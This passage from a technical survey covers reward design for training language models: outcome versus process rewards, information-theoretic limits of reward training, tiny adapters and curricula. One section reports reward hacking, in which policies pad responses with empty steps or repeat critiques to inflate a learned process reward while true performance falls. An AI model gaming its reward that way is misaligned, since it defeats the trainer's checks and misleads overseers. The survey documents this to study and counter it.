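¼ · (1 − n/2^(H−1)).

With 20 steps, reducing the shortfall below 1/8 takes more than 262,144 trajectories, even though the transitions are deterministic and C_sa is at most 2. If the data marked each step as right or wrong, one trajectory would reveal all 20 correct actions.

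The paper uses a coefficient κ to measure how much information an outcome preserves. For each pair of candidate reward functions, it divides the average squared difference between their step rewards, summed over the steps, by the average squared difference between their outcomes. κ is the largest of these ratios. Suppose one of two actions is right at each of 20 steps and the data come from random choices. Then κ is 1 if the outcome is the number of correct steps, but about 10 million if the outcome is only whether every step was correct. The number of trajectories required is polynomial if κ and a similar coefficient for the Bellman equation are small and the rule that combines the steps meets some regularity conditions.

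### Learners that collect their own episodes

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, ask what happens when the learner chooses its own actions and sees one noisy total per episode. If the class contains Q⋆ and the true reward function and is complete, the required number of episodes is at most of order

coverability · H³ · log |F| / ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors. Coverability is small if different policies keep reaching much the same states. A known algorithm with per-step rewards has a guarantee that is better by about one factor of H, so the totals cost little when coverability is small.

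The algorithm chooses a value function and a reward function together. It favours a pair that predicts a high value, fits the observed total rewards and nearly satisfies the Bellman equation. It then runs the corresponding policy for h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest of the episode, once for each h from 1 to H. Switching at different points helps separate the contributions of early and late actions.

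A simpler method is to fit the rewards first and then plan with them. Chen, Jia and colleagues show that this method can fail forever, using a two-step example in which only the second action matters.

| Reward function | First step | Second step, action 1 | Second step, action 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| False | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If the learner takes action 2, both functions predict a total of 0.39. A learner that has settled on the false function ranks action 2 best, so it keeps taking that action and never gets evidence against the function. A single trial of action 1 would tell the two functions apart, because the true one predicts 0.40 and the false one predicts 0.38. The failure therefore comes from the algorithm rather than from outcome rewards.

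If transitions are deterministic, as in text, the learner needs only a class that contains Q⋆. The reward of a step is then the value of the chosen action minus the best value in the next state, so each candidate for Q⋆ predicts a total that the learner can compare with the observed one. This version's guarantee has a factor of H⁴ instead of H³. It also depends on coverability, which is 1,048,576 in the 20-token task. Even if keeping policies close to the base model reduces coverability to 1,000, the H³ formula gives about 11 billion episodes for ε = 0.1, far more than trying every string would take.

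### Rewards that cancel

Chen, Jia and colleagues also prove that outcome rewards can be exponentially worse than per-step rewards, even with two steps and known transitions. Let v be a hidden vector of length 1 in d dimensions. In the first step, the learner chooses a vector a from a large set that includes v. The inner product of any two different vectors in the set is at most ⅔. The second action has no effect. The average rewards are

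first step: ⅓ · [1 + ⟨a, v⟩ + ReLU(⟨a, v⟩ − ⅔)],

second step: ⅓ · [1 − ⟨a, v⟩],

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Both are generalised linear functions: they depend on a only through the inner product ⟨a, v⟩, and their slopes stay between fixed limits.

A learner that sees the second reward can subtract it from ⅓ and obtain a noisy measurement of ⟨a, v⟩/3. This is an ordinary linear bandit, which takes about d²/ε² episodes. In the total, the two linear terms cancel, leaving

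⅔ + ⅓ · ReLU(⟨a, v⟩ − ⅔).

The total averages 7/9 if a = v and ⅔ for every other choice, so a wrong choice gives no hint of the direction of v. The set can contain about 1.5^(d/2) vectors, or 4 × 10¹⁷ for d = 200. Learning from outcome rewards requires a number of episodes at least proportional to the number of vectors, while learning from per-step rewards requires on the order of 4 million episodes for the same d and ε = 0.1.

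What remains is a ReLU bandit, a one-step problem whose reward is flat except in a small region around v. Any algorithm that solved the two-step problem from outcome rewards would also solve this bandit, since its first choice serves as the bandit's action. Dong, Yang and Ma had already shown that such rewards are hard to maximise. In *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they prove a lower bound of order ε^(−(d−2)) for one-layer networks with ReLU units. Foster, Kakade and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with the decision-estimation coefficient, which for a ReLU bandit is at least

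min{e^(d/8)/(24γ), 1/8}.

The coefficient for an ordinary bandit with A arms is about A/(4γ), so a ReLU bandit with d = 200 is at least comparable to an ordinary bandit with 12 billion arms.

The hard problem has known, deterministic transitions, as text generation does, so that property of language models doesn't rule it out. The guarantee for small coverability doesn't rule it out either, because each first action leads to a different state, which makes coverability as large as the number of vectors. But the problem is hard only if the cancellation is almost exact. If 1% of the linear term survived in the total, the learner could again estimate the direction of v, using roughly 10,000 times as many episodes as with per-step rewards. For d = 200, that is far below 4 × 10¹⁷.

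### A check on every token

For tasks with exactly one correct response, the error that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu can reach with outcome rewards depends on how likely the base model is to produce the whole response. With process rewards, the error depends on how likely the model is to produce just the next correct token. They assume these rewards come from a checker that returns 1 if a partial response matches the correct one so far and 0 otherwise.

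The learner proceeds as it does with outcome rewards, but if its first attempt at a prompt fails, it builds the next response token by token. At each position, it draws tokens from the same mixture of the base model and uniform guessing until the checker accepts one or it reaches the maximum number of attempts. A policy-gradient update then makes the accepted tokens more likely.

The relevant property of the base model is the token-level likelihood quantile:

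Q_TL(ε) is the largest α such that, on at least a fraction 1 − ε of prompts, the base model gives each correct token a probability greater than α, given the correct tokens before it.

As with the quantile for whole responses, α is the limiting value at a jump. For responses of N tokens with k options each and a margin of γ, an error of ε takes about

N · min{1/Q_TL(ε), k} / γ² + 1/(γ²ε) reward queries,

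apart from logarithmic factors. The number grows linearly with length and never contains kᴺ, because even uniform guessing finds the next token in about k attempts. The following table compares the two kinds of reward for a base model that does no better than guessing, with γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01.

| Task | Outcome reward | Process reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 tokens, 2 options each | 105 million | 14,000 |
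| 128 tokens, 32 options each | about 10¹⁹⁵ | 420,000 |

The synthetic experiment in the same paper is consistent with this. On prompts that the base model had almost no chance of answering correctly, process rewards raised the average likelihood of a correct response, whereas outcome rewards left it at zero. With process rewards, the overall error also kept falling instead of levelling off.

The comparison is less favourable to process rewards when it includes the data needed to build the checker. A checker that compares each token with a stored correct response needs someone to have written that response, and the trainer could instead use the response for supervised learning. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu acknowledge that a base model trained with one simple learning rate, then improved with process rewards, doesn't outperform supervised training with a better learning rate on the same number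 of labelled examples.

Process rewards are more useful if a checker can judge a step without knowing the full solution. A proof checker can judge whether a step is logically valid in this way, but a valid step may not help complete the proof, so the checker's verdict is weaker than the one in the theorem.

### Process rewards estimated from outcomes

A trainer can also estimate the value of a partial response by completing it many times and counting successes. Let μ be the policy that writes the completions, and let V(s) be its average final reward after the partial response s. The advantage of a token is V after the token minus V before it. Over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel:

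sum of advantages = final reward − V(prompt).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so maximising the total advantage is equivalent to maximising the final reward. Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy μ are valid process rewards in this sense, but that using the values themselves can lead to a suboptimal policy.

Suppose μ samples one of two first tokens with equal probability. After token A, every completion earns 0.8. After token B, one completion earns 1, but μ samples it only 10% of the time, and the others earn 0. The values along a path through A are 0.8 and 0.8, which sum to 1.6. Along the best path through B they are 0.1 and 1, which sum to 1.1, so summing values ranks this path lower even though it earns more. Summing advantages gives 0.35 for the path through A and 0.55 for the best path through B, which ranks them correctly.

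These process rewards need no additional human labels, but they require many more outcome queries. If the chance of success is near one half, estimating it with a standard error of 0.05 takes 100 completions. Doing so after each of 20 steps in a single response takes 2,000 completions. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out that robots usually can't use this method because they can't return to an intermediate state at will.

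The estimates are also least useful when the base model almost never succeeds. In the 20-token task, if the difficulty is spread evenly over the tokens, a correct first token raises the chance of success from 0.1% to only 0.14%. The learner would need about 2,100 completions starting from that token for a 95% chance of seeing one success, and that success would already reveal the whole answer.

### Experiments with denser rewards

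Lightman and colleagues made an early argument for process supervision in 2023, in work where people checked every step of a model's solutions to mathematics problems. They used these labels to train a verifier, a model that picks the most promising of several candidate solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over a verifier trained on final answers at about 8%. This figure measures how well a verifier selects answers, not how much reward data a policy needs.

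*Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) tests reward training on logical puzzles. Its reward combines the final answer with a score for matching a reference line of reasoning. When the reasoning score had no weight, training made the model worse than the pretrained baseline on abductive problems, which ask for an explanation of given facts. A weight of 20% was enough to recover the lost performance.

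Other attempts failed. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tested many process rewards on three model sizes and two datasets. It tried several ways of dividing the reasoning into steps, and scored the steps with fixed rules, measures of the model's uncertainty or another language model. None of these rewards helped, and those that seemed plausible worked for only one kind of problem, such as linear algebra but not logic.

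A trainer can also make the outcome reward more informative. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They used GRPO with five rollouts per question and compared three rewards. The first is 1 for an answer that exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The second gives partial credit for overlapping words. The third adds to this a reward of 0.1 for responses that have no overlap but are in a valid format. All three are outcome rewards rather than process rewards, because each assigns one score to the whole rollout.

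The table shows results on seven sets of test questions, using the best checkpoint from the first 180 training steps. Before training, the model answered 9.2% of the questions exactly.

| Training reward | Exact answers, average of three runs | Range over the runs | Unfinished rollouts on multi-step questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 27.1% | 24.9–30.1% | 22.8% |
| Partial credit | 30.5% | 28.3–31.8% | 12.7% |
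| Partial credit and format | 30.7% | 29.2–32.2% | 5.0% |

Training for exact matches produced fewer exact matches than training for partial credit, with all three random seeds. A likely reason is that GRPO learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal. Early in training, fewer than 5% of rollouts matched exactly. At that rate, at least 77% of groups of five contain no match, but partial credit can still rank the wrong answers in those groups. Jayadas and colleagues propose this explanation but could not test it directly because they did not record the spread of scores within groups.

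The evidence for the ranking is also limited. If the reward made no difference, a reward chosen in advance would still have a 1 in 27 chance of coming last in all three runs. When each run continued to its own limit, exact match came last in only two of the three. The team also chose the best checkpoints using the same questions it used for the final results.

Results at other scales are mixed. Jayadas and colleagues cite a study of a model with 7 billion parameters in which partial credit also did better, and another, of a model with at least 3 billion, in which it did worse because the model stopped giving final answers. Larger groups might help as much as a denser reward, since they are more likely to contain a success.

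### When the process reward is wrong

A program that checks a final answer can be very reliable, but most process rewards come from a learned model. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that such models can be biased and poorly calibrated, and that a policy can learn to exploit their errors. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), a policy can raise its score with long but empty steps, because step scores are noisier than outcome scores.

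*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained to judge responses and write critiques, with similarity to human critiques as the process reward. When the reward measured only how many points from the human critiques the model included, the model wrote far too many critiques. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalised irrelevant points. Late in training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, which raised the process reward while the outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the program that scored similarity to check for repetition first.

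Adding up step scores encourages padding. Five good steps scored 0.95 each add up to 4.75, but 30 empty steps scored 0.5 each add up to 15. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cites work that identifies this summation as a main cause of exploitation. The proposed remedy defines the value of a step as the lowest of the scores that follow, so extra steps can't raise it. In the example, the good response then scores 0.95 and the padded one 0.5.

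Another remedy is to keep the outcome reward as a check. *PRPO* (2026) combines it with process rewards to guard against the premature policy collapse that training on process rewards alone might cause. In the 20-token task, suppose a learned model marks each token with an independent 5% chance of error. A learner that trusts all 20 marks finds the correct string only 36% of the time. Asking again doesn't help if the model always gives the same marks. But with a reliable check on the complete string, the learner can test the string that the marks imply, then all strings that differ from it in one or two tokens. This takes at most 211 outcome queries and succeeds 92% of the time.

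## Does one bit per attempt cap what reward training can teach?

An outcome reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, however many tokens the response contains. In 2025 several writers concluded from this that reward training passes very little information to a language model. The bound they relied on is correct, but it limits the information in the rewards, and a model can sometimes improve a great deal with very little information.

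### The argument

John Schulman used the argument to explain an experiment. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* compares full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small correction:

W′ = W + γBA.

Here γ is a constant, and A and B are narrow matrices whose shared inner dimension is the rank. Low-rank adapters performed worse than full fine-tuning in supervised training on large datasets, but even rank-1 adapters matched it in policy-gradient training on mathematics problems.

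Schulman's explanation is that supervised learning gets information from every token, whereas a policy-gradient method gets one number per rollout. One of the runs used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, or 320,000 bits at one bit per rollout. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 3 million parameters, more than enough to store that much information. By the same count, the 5.3 million rollouts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about two thirds of a megabyte.

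In *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?*, Lu (2025) summarises a similar argument by Yingru Li. Li considers the bottleneck structural because, once a method reduces all the rewards in a rollout to one number, neither a larger model nor more computation can extract more information from it.

The philosopher Toby Ord extends the comparison to compute in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of pre-training. A reasoning model of that period wrote over 10,000 tokens before it received a reward, so it gained less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agent tasks that take a million tokens, the gain is less than one millionth of a bit per token. Pre-training therefore provides between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token. Ord stresses that these amounts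 of information are upper limits and that a learner may absorb much less. He suspects that reward training makes models very good at the tasks they train on but adds less breadth than pre-training did.

### What one reward can reveal

Let θ be what the learner wants to find out, such as which response is correct, and let h be everything it has seen so far. The learner draws a response y from its current policy, using its own random numbers. Given h, the response therefore carries no information about θ, and only the reward r can add any:

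I(θ; y, r | h) = H(r | y, h) − H(r | y, θ, h) ≤ H(p).

I is the mutual information, p is the probability of success that the learner would predict before the rollout, and

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. A policy-gradient update may change billions of weights, but the trainer calculates it from y and r, so it can't contain more information about θ than they do. Thinking Machines Lab gives a version of this proof, and *sft v rl* (2025), a personal blog post, works it out for a simple model in which the last token is the answer.

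| Chance of success | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per rollout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

So an attempt provides at most one bit on average, and only when success and failure are equally likely. *sft v rl* records Rishabh Agarwal's objection that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change a model more than confirming a common one. The table shows that a rare success does provide many bits, but the failures before it provide almost none, so the average stays low.

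The one-bit limit gives only a minimum for the number of rewards a task needs. As with Fano's inequality, the actual number may be much higher, because each attempt may supply far less than one bit. Finding the correct one of 1,000 equally likely candidates takes only about 10 bits, but a learner that tests them one at a time needs about 500 guesses on average.

Noise lowers the rate further through the term H(r | y, θ, h), the uncertainty about the reward that would remain even if the learner knew θ. If an annotator prefers the better of two responses 73% of the time, as in the Bradley–Terry example with a reward gap of 1, one comparison provides at most 0.16 bits about which response is better.

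The loss is larger when the learner must detect a small improvement. Suppose a model's accuracy is either 90% or 91%, with equal probability, and each test uses a fresh random problem. Each reward has about 0.45 bits of entropy, but only about 0.0002 bits concern which accuracy is right. The rest reflects chance and the choice of problem. By the two-point method, answering this one yes-or-no question with both error probabilities below 5% takes at least 2,700 rollouts.

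Several rollouts on one prompt can also provide overlapping information. If each prompt has a single correct answer and K rollouts contain M different answers, the rewards can form only M + 1 patterns, one for each answer that might be correct and one in which all fail. *sft v rl* therefore bounds the information about the answer at log₂(M + 1) bits, which is at most log₂(K + 1). For 32 rollouts this is about 5 bits instead of 32, which reduces the total for the 10,000 problems from 320,000 bits to about 50,000. This tighter bound assumes that the correct answers are the only unknowns. Rewards that also depended on reasoning quality could form more patterns.

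### Information from outside and information already there

The proof assumes that the learner wrote the text itself. A compiler's error message or a web page comes from outside the learner and may contain thousands of bits about the environment. A policy-gradient method that learns only from the final score doesn't use those bits directly, but a method that also trains the model to predict such text would. Thinking Machines Lab accepts this and says the one-bit-per-episode figure may apply only to policy gradients.

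The correct answer to a well-posed mathematics problem follows from the question, so a learner with unlimited computing power could find it without rewards. When a model assigns a probability of 0.001 to the correct answer, much of its uncertainty comes from calculations it hasn't done, and reasoning can resolve that uncertainty without new data.

Information theory normally doesn't distinguish between having information and being able to use it. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) builds on V-information, an alternative theory that counts only the information a learner with limited abilities can extract. The paper measures the gap between delivered and usable information by the number of extra calls to a verifier. In reward training on mathematics, the sampled text adds nothing to what an ideal observer could know, but it may contain the calculation that makes existing knowledge usable.

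### Are the bits in pre-training data worth as much?

Ord checks his estimate of 3 bits per token against the size of GPT-4. He assumes the model has about 10¹² parameters of 32 bits each and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens, which gives 3 bits of storage per token. But a 32-bit parameter usually holds less than 32 bits of learned information. Thinking Machines Lab cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. With that figure, the same calculation gives 0.2 bits per token, and the advantage of pre-training over a 10,000-token rollout shrinks from a factor of 30,000 to 2,000.

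The loss on a token also includes unpredictability that no amount of training can remove. For example, the word after "Her favourite colour is" depends on a fact that the model has no way of knowing. If a model loses 3 bits per token and a perfect predictor would lose 2.9, further training can reduce the model's loss by at most 0.1 bits per token.

Most of what a model can learn from text has little to do with any particular task. Predicting the next word of a forum comment may teach a model more about how people write without improving its algebra. Ord himself notes that the exact wording of a hasty comment has little value, whereas success or failure is nearly always relevant to the task.

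*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) bases a hypothesis about fine-tuning on this difference. A supervised learner has to imitate every token of a demonstration because nothing marks which tokens matter. With rewards, habits that cause success keep occurring with high scores, while the effects of irrelevant habits tend to cancel out. After 10,000 independent rollouts, for example, a habit unrelated to success typically has a chance correlation with reward of only about 0.01.

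A more speculative explanation is that pre-training is a noisy way to learn any one task. Improving next-word prediction means improving at many small tasks at once, and their updates may interfere with each other. Rewarding a single task would remove this interference and allow rapid progress on skills that pre-training had left unfinished. That would also explain why gains are often narrow and why the method needs a strong base model. This is still a conjecture, and rewards are noisy too, because a successful rollout strengthens all its tokens, including those that didn't help.

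### How many bits does an improvement require?

The answer depends on how many policies are good enough and how easily the learner can reach one of them from the base model. Suppose that a fraction q of the candidate policies would succeed. Finding one of them takes about

log₂(1/q) bits.

If one candidate in a million is good enough, that is about 20 bits, even if the full description of each candidate takes a gigabyte. (The fractional covering number is a worst-case version of 1/q.)

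Suppose a model gives short answers and is right 60% of the time, but would be right 90% of the time if it wrote out its steps. Choosing between these two styles takes one bit. If the learner samples about ten rollouts in each style and picks the one with the better average, it chooses correctly 95% of the time. The right choice raises accuracy by 30 percentage points on all problems of this kind, including those for which the learner never saw a reward. The learner needs very little new information because the model could already solve the problems.

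Now suppose the model must learn a random three-digit code for each of many customers. Each code takes 10 bits, and knowing one doesn't help with the others. The 5.3 million rewards in the DeepSeek run could provide enough information for at most about 530,000 codes. At an average of 500 guesses per code, they would be enough for only about 10,600. One bit per attempt is a serious limit for this task, but the number of guesses needed is far more restrictive.

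Most reasoning tasks probably lie between these examples, because problems share methods but some also require a particular fact or an unusual step. The number of rollouts alone therefore doesn't determine how much reward training can improve a model. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), a general treatment of data-efficient agents, accordingly examines which information an agent should seek and which it should retain.

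### Thirteen trained parameters

Morris and colleagues tested how small an update can be and still improve mathematical reasoning. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes a weight matrix W to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V come from a truncated singular value decomposition of W, which keeps only its strongest directions. P₁ to P_u are random and stay fixed. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which all the layers can share, so an adapter can consist of a single trained number.

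The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. Accuracy on the held-out problems reached 91% with a 13-parameter adapter and 95% with a 120-parameter one. Supervised fine-tuning with adapters of the same sizes reached 83% and 84%.

Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Training used four rollouts per problem over three passes through the data, which produced 90,000 binary rewards. If the success rate was between 76% and 91%, those rewards could carry at most 39,000 to 72,000 bits in total, depending on the rate. The finished adapter can't retain more than 208 of them. Everything else the model needs to solve the problems must come from the base model and the adapter's fixed construction.

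This shows that a large update wasn't necessary, but not that 208 rewards would have been enough. Finding a good adapter is much harder than describing one, because a learner that doesn't know the 13 numbers must estimate from noisy scores which changes help. The result also undermines the argument that rank-1 LoRA works because it has room for all the reward information, since an adapter with room for less than 1% of that information also worked well.

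The model's improvement is less clear than its final score. The paper's text puts the untrained model's accuracy at 76%, which implies a gain of 15 points. But a table of further results lists 88.2% for the untrained model, a figure from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, and 76.0% for the smaller model with 3 billion parameters. If 88.2% is the right comparison, reward training added only about 3 points, and supervised training with 13 parameters made the model worse. The team tried seven learning rates for each adapter size and reported the best, averaged over three runs, which can slightly inflate the scores.

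The harder tests leave more room for improvement. In runs on more difficult problems, training 13 parameters raised the average over six benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training 196 raised it to 53.2%. Full fine-tuning reached 55.2%. The untrained and fully trained scores again come from *SimpleRL-Zoo*, so differences in testing could account for part of the gap.

The number of trained parameters needed depends heavily on the base model. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models to reach the same performance, and Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. They also suggest that the adapter may mainly change the style of the answers, for instance by making them longer, while the knowledge was already in the base model.

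### What a small update guarantees

A small adapter offers one firm guarantee, which concerns overfitting. An adapter of C bits has at most 2ᶜ possible settings, so the counting argument for finite function classes applies to it. If the m training problems are a random sample of the problems of interest, that argument and Hoeffding's inequality give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

training accuracy − true accuracy ≤ √[(C · log 2 + log(1/δ)) / (2m)].

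For C = 208, m = 7,500 and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is 0.099. So, with 95% confidence, overfitting accounts for at most about 10 points of the 13-parameter adapter's training accuracy, whatever the training method. The bound holds only if the base model hadn't already seen the training problems, so contamination of the kind suspected for Qwen would invalidate it.

Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applies a more refined bound of this type to a 4-billion-parameter model. With about 500,000 training prompts, the adapter can be no larger than a few kilobytes, so the researchers trained a large adapter on rewards, then transferred its behaviour to a tiny one. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy exceeded the base model's measured accuracy by 9 to 51%. The guarantee covers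 new problems from the same distribution, not new kinds of task.

Their results may also help explain why supervised learning did so badly in the 13-parameter experiment. During the transfer, the small model wrote its own responses and the large one supplied a training signal for every token. Training the small model directly on rewards instead lowered the guaranteed accuracy by about 15% on average, so a tiny adapter can make good use of dense supervision. The supervised learner in Morris and colleagues' comparison had to imitate answers it hadn't written. They mention this difference as a possible influence, and it may explain part of the gap between 83% and 91%.

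### Learning from one example

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reduced the number of problems instead of the number of parameters. Morris and colleagues cite it as evidence that reward training can improve reasoning with a single example in some settings. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one carefully selected mathematics problem improved performance in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several disciplines worked even better. If this result holds widely, it counts against the idea that reward training must have narrow effects.

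A single stored answer can score any number of attempts, so one training example can produce many rewards. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, even 100,000 rewards provide no more than 10 bits about the outside world. They can still show which of the model's habits tend to lead to the right answer, but that information comes from computation rather than new labels.

Ten bits can't contain the solutions to thousands of other problems, so a broad improvement from one example must come mostly from abilities the base model already had. The count also leaves out the information used to choose the example. If researchers try many candidates and keep the one that gives the best results on a set of test questions, the answers to those questions have also influenced the training.

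Contamination makes such gains harder to interpret. Thinking Machines Lab chose a Llama model for its main mathematics runs because Qwen's pre-training included data that improves mathematical performance, which makes it difficult to isolate what reward training adds. Gains can also come from changes in format. A correct answer scores 0 if it is outside the text the checker reads, so a model's score can rise just because it learns the expected format. A control run that rewards only the format would show how much of a gain comes from this.

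### Bringing out an ability or teaching it

*Bits That Count* tries to measure the difference between abilities that training brings out and abilities that it teaches. The measure is excess description length (EDL), whose theory *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) develops. To calculate it, one adds up the bits needed to encode the training labels one after another with the model as it learns, and subtracts the bits that the finished model would need for the same number of fresh labels:

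EDL = total loss during training − n · (loss per label of the finished model),

with n labels and all losses in bits. Subtracting the second term removes the part of the labels that remains unpredictable after training.

Suppose a model has a loss of 1 bit on each of the first ten labels and then identifies the task, so its loss is 0.1 bits on each of the remaining 990. Its EDL is 10 × (1 − 0.1) = 9 bits. Another model learns an unfamiliar skill gradually over 10,000 labels, with an average loss of 0.5 bits and a final loss of 0.1 bits. Its EDL is 10,000 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 4,000 bits.

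*Bits That Count* finds the same contrast in experiments on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other tasks. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example could unlock much of its best performance. Teaching a comparable ability took orders of magnitude more bits. Controlled experiments linked the difference to the model's prior knowledge of the task. A model that fails a test of a dangerous skill may therefore need very little further training to pass it.

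An ability with a low EDL can still take many attempts to bring out with rewards, because labelled examples deliver the required bits directly and rewards don't. For example, a model might be able to solve a class of problems only when its response begins with a particular string of 20 binary tokens. One demonstration is enough to bring out the ability for the whole class, but a learner with only outcome rewards and no clue about the string has to search for it blindly, as in the 20-token task.

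## Which changes to training save data, and how much room is left?

Blind search for such a string takes many rollouts because each failed one rules out only one candidate. Some changes to training divide the number of reward queries by the same factor at every target accuracy. Others improve the rate, so the factor grows as the target error shrinks. The largest savings usually come from changing the problem so that the learner gets information the original lower bound didn't allow for, which someone has to supply.

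### Choosing prompts

Many trainers prefer prompts that the current model solves about half the time. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most H(p) bits when the pass rate is p, and H(p) is largest at p = 1/2. GRPO also learns only from groups that contain both successes and failures.

| Pass rate | Bits per rollout, at most | Groups of eight with both outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 99.2% |
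| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.47 | 57% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.08 | 7.7% |

The effect of an update also depends on the pass rate p. An update that raises the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), by a small amount s raises the pass rate by about p(1 − p) · s, which is 0.25 · s when p is 50% and 0.01 · s when p is 1%.

This supports a pass rate of one half as a rule of thumb, but doesn't prove that it is the best rate. If a faulty checker accepts half of all answers at random, the pass rate stays at one half and the model learns nothing from the prompt. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.1% may be the only one that exercises a skill the model lacks.

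The amount of data saved also depends on how the trainer finds the right prompts. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two existing systems. DAPO discards prompts whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong. PCL trains a model to predict difficulty and picks prompts in the middle range. DAPO has to score a prompt's rollouts before it can discard the prompt, so at a pass rate of 1% it needs about 13 groups of 8 rollouts, or 104 reward queries, for each group it can use. PCL can avoid many of those queries if its predictions are good.

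Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a learner can save rollouts by choosing its own prompts, a method called autocurriculum. Their algorithm adapts boosting, a classical technique for combining many mediocre predictors into an accurate one. It trains a series of models and answers by vote. Each new model has to be right on only three quarters of a reweighted set of prompts. A prompt's weight is how much a correct answer from the new model would reduce the chance of a wrong final vote, assuming that each later model is right with probability ¾.

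Suppose five models take a majority vote. When the learner trains the fifth, a prompt has weight 1 if exactly two of the first four models got it right. Otherwise the fifth vote can't change the result, so the prompt has weight 0. Like the rule of thumb, the algorithm avoids prompts that are already solved or hopeless, but it identifies them by the earlier models' votes rather than by a target pass rate.

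The number of models grows only like log(1/ε). Each one trains on about d prompts, where d measures the size of the policy class and is at most log₂ |Π| for a class Π of policies. If the base model gives the correct response to every prompt with probability at least 1/C_cov, finding that response takes about C_cov rollouts. The totals, apart from logarithmic factors, are

d · C_cov / ε rollouts without a curriculum,

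d · C_cov + d/ε rollouts with one.

For d = 1,000, C_cov = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the total falls from 100 million to 1.1 million, ignoring constants. At ε = 0.001, it falls from 1 billion to 2 million. This improves the rate for both reward queries and rollouts. The number of distinct prompts stays at about d/ε.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's learner achieved the same kind of saving by trying its current policy before falling back on the base model. Their lower bound shows that no choice of prompts can remove the coverage term for their linear class.

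The theorem assumes a perfect checker, a single correct answer per prompt and policies that always give the same response to the same prompt. Its learning method outputs a vote of many models instead of a single model. At ε = 0.01, the number of models is 74 times a constant that the proof takes to be large.

### Building shorter problems

Prompt selection doesn't help when every available prompt is too hard. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) let the learner construct easier prompts. They study computations that read one symbol at a time and update a state by a fixed but unknown rule, such as keeping a running total modulo 10. The learner must predict the state after T steps.

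Suppose the base model gets each step right 90% of the time. It gets a block of 10 steps right 35% of the time, but all 200 steps right only about once in 1.4 billion attempts. A learner that has only the 200-step problem would need that many rollouts on average to see one correct solution. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a learner can start with short blocks, check their final states, and combine what it learns to solve longer problems. The base model then needs good coverage only at the length of a block.

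A related theorem covers a learner that can request the correct state at any step. Labelling every step of a T-step computation takes T labels. With a curriculum, the learner needs only 2 to the power of roughly √(log T) labels, which grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of T.

Both results rely on the current state containing everything that matters for the next step. Any segment of the computation is therefore a separate problem with a final state that can be checked. A fragment of a mathematical proof often has no comparable result to check.

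The 20-token task has no shorter version either, unless someone provides a checker for part of the string. With one checker for the first ten tokens and another for the last ten, 2,046 queries would be enough, compared with about a million for the whole string. These checkers change the problem, as the prefix checker did in the discussion of process rewards.

### Choosing which responses people compare

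Trainers can need fewer human preference labels if they choose informative pairs of responses to compare. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, tested double Thompson sampling, which draws both responses according to the probability that each is the best one. Used with a reward model that represented its own uncertainty, this method reached a high level of performance with far fewer queries than ordinary sampling. They updated only the reward model, not the language model.

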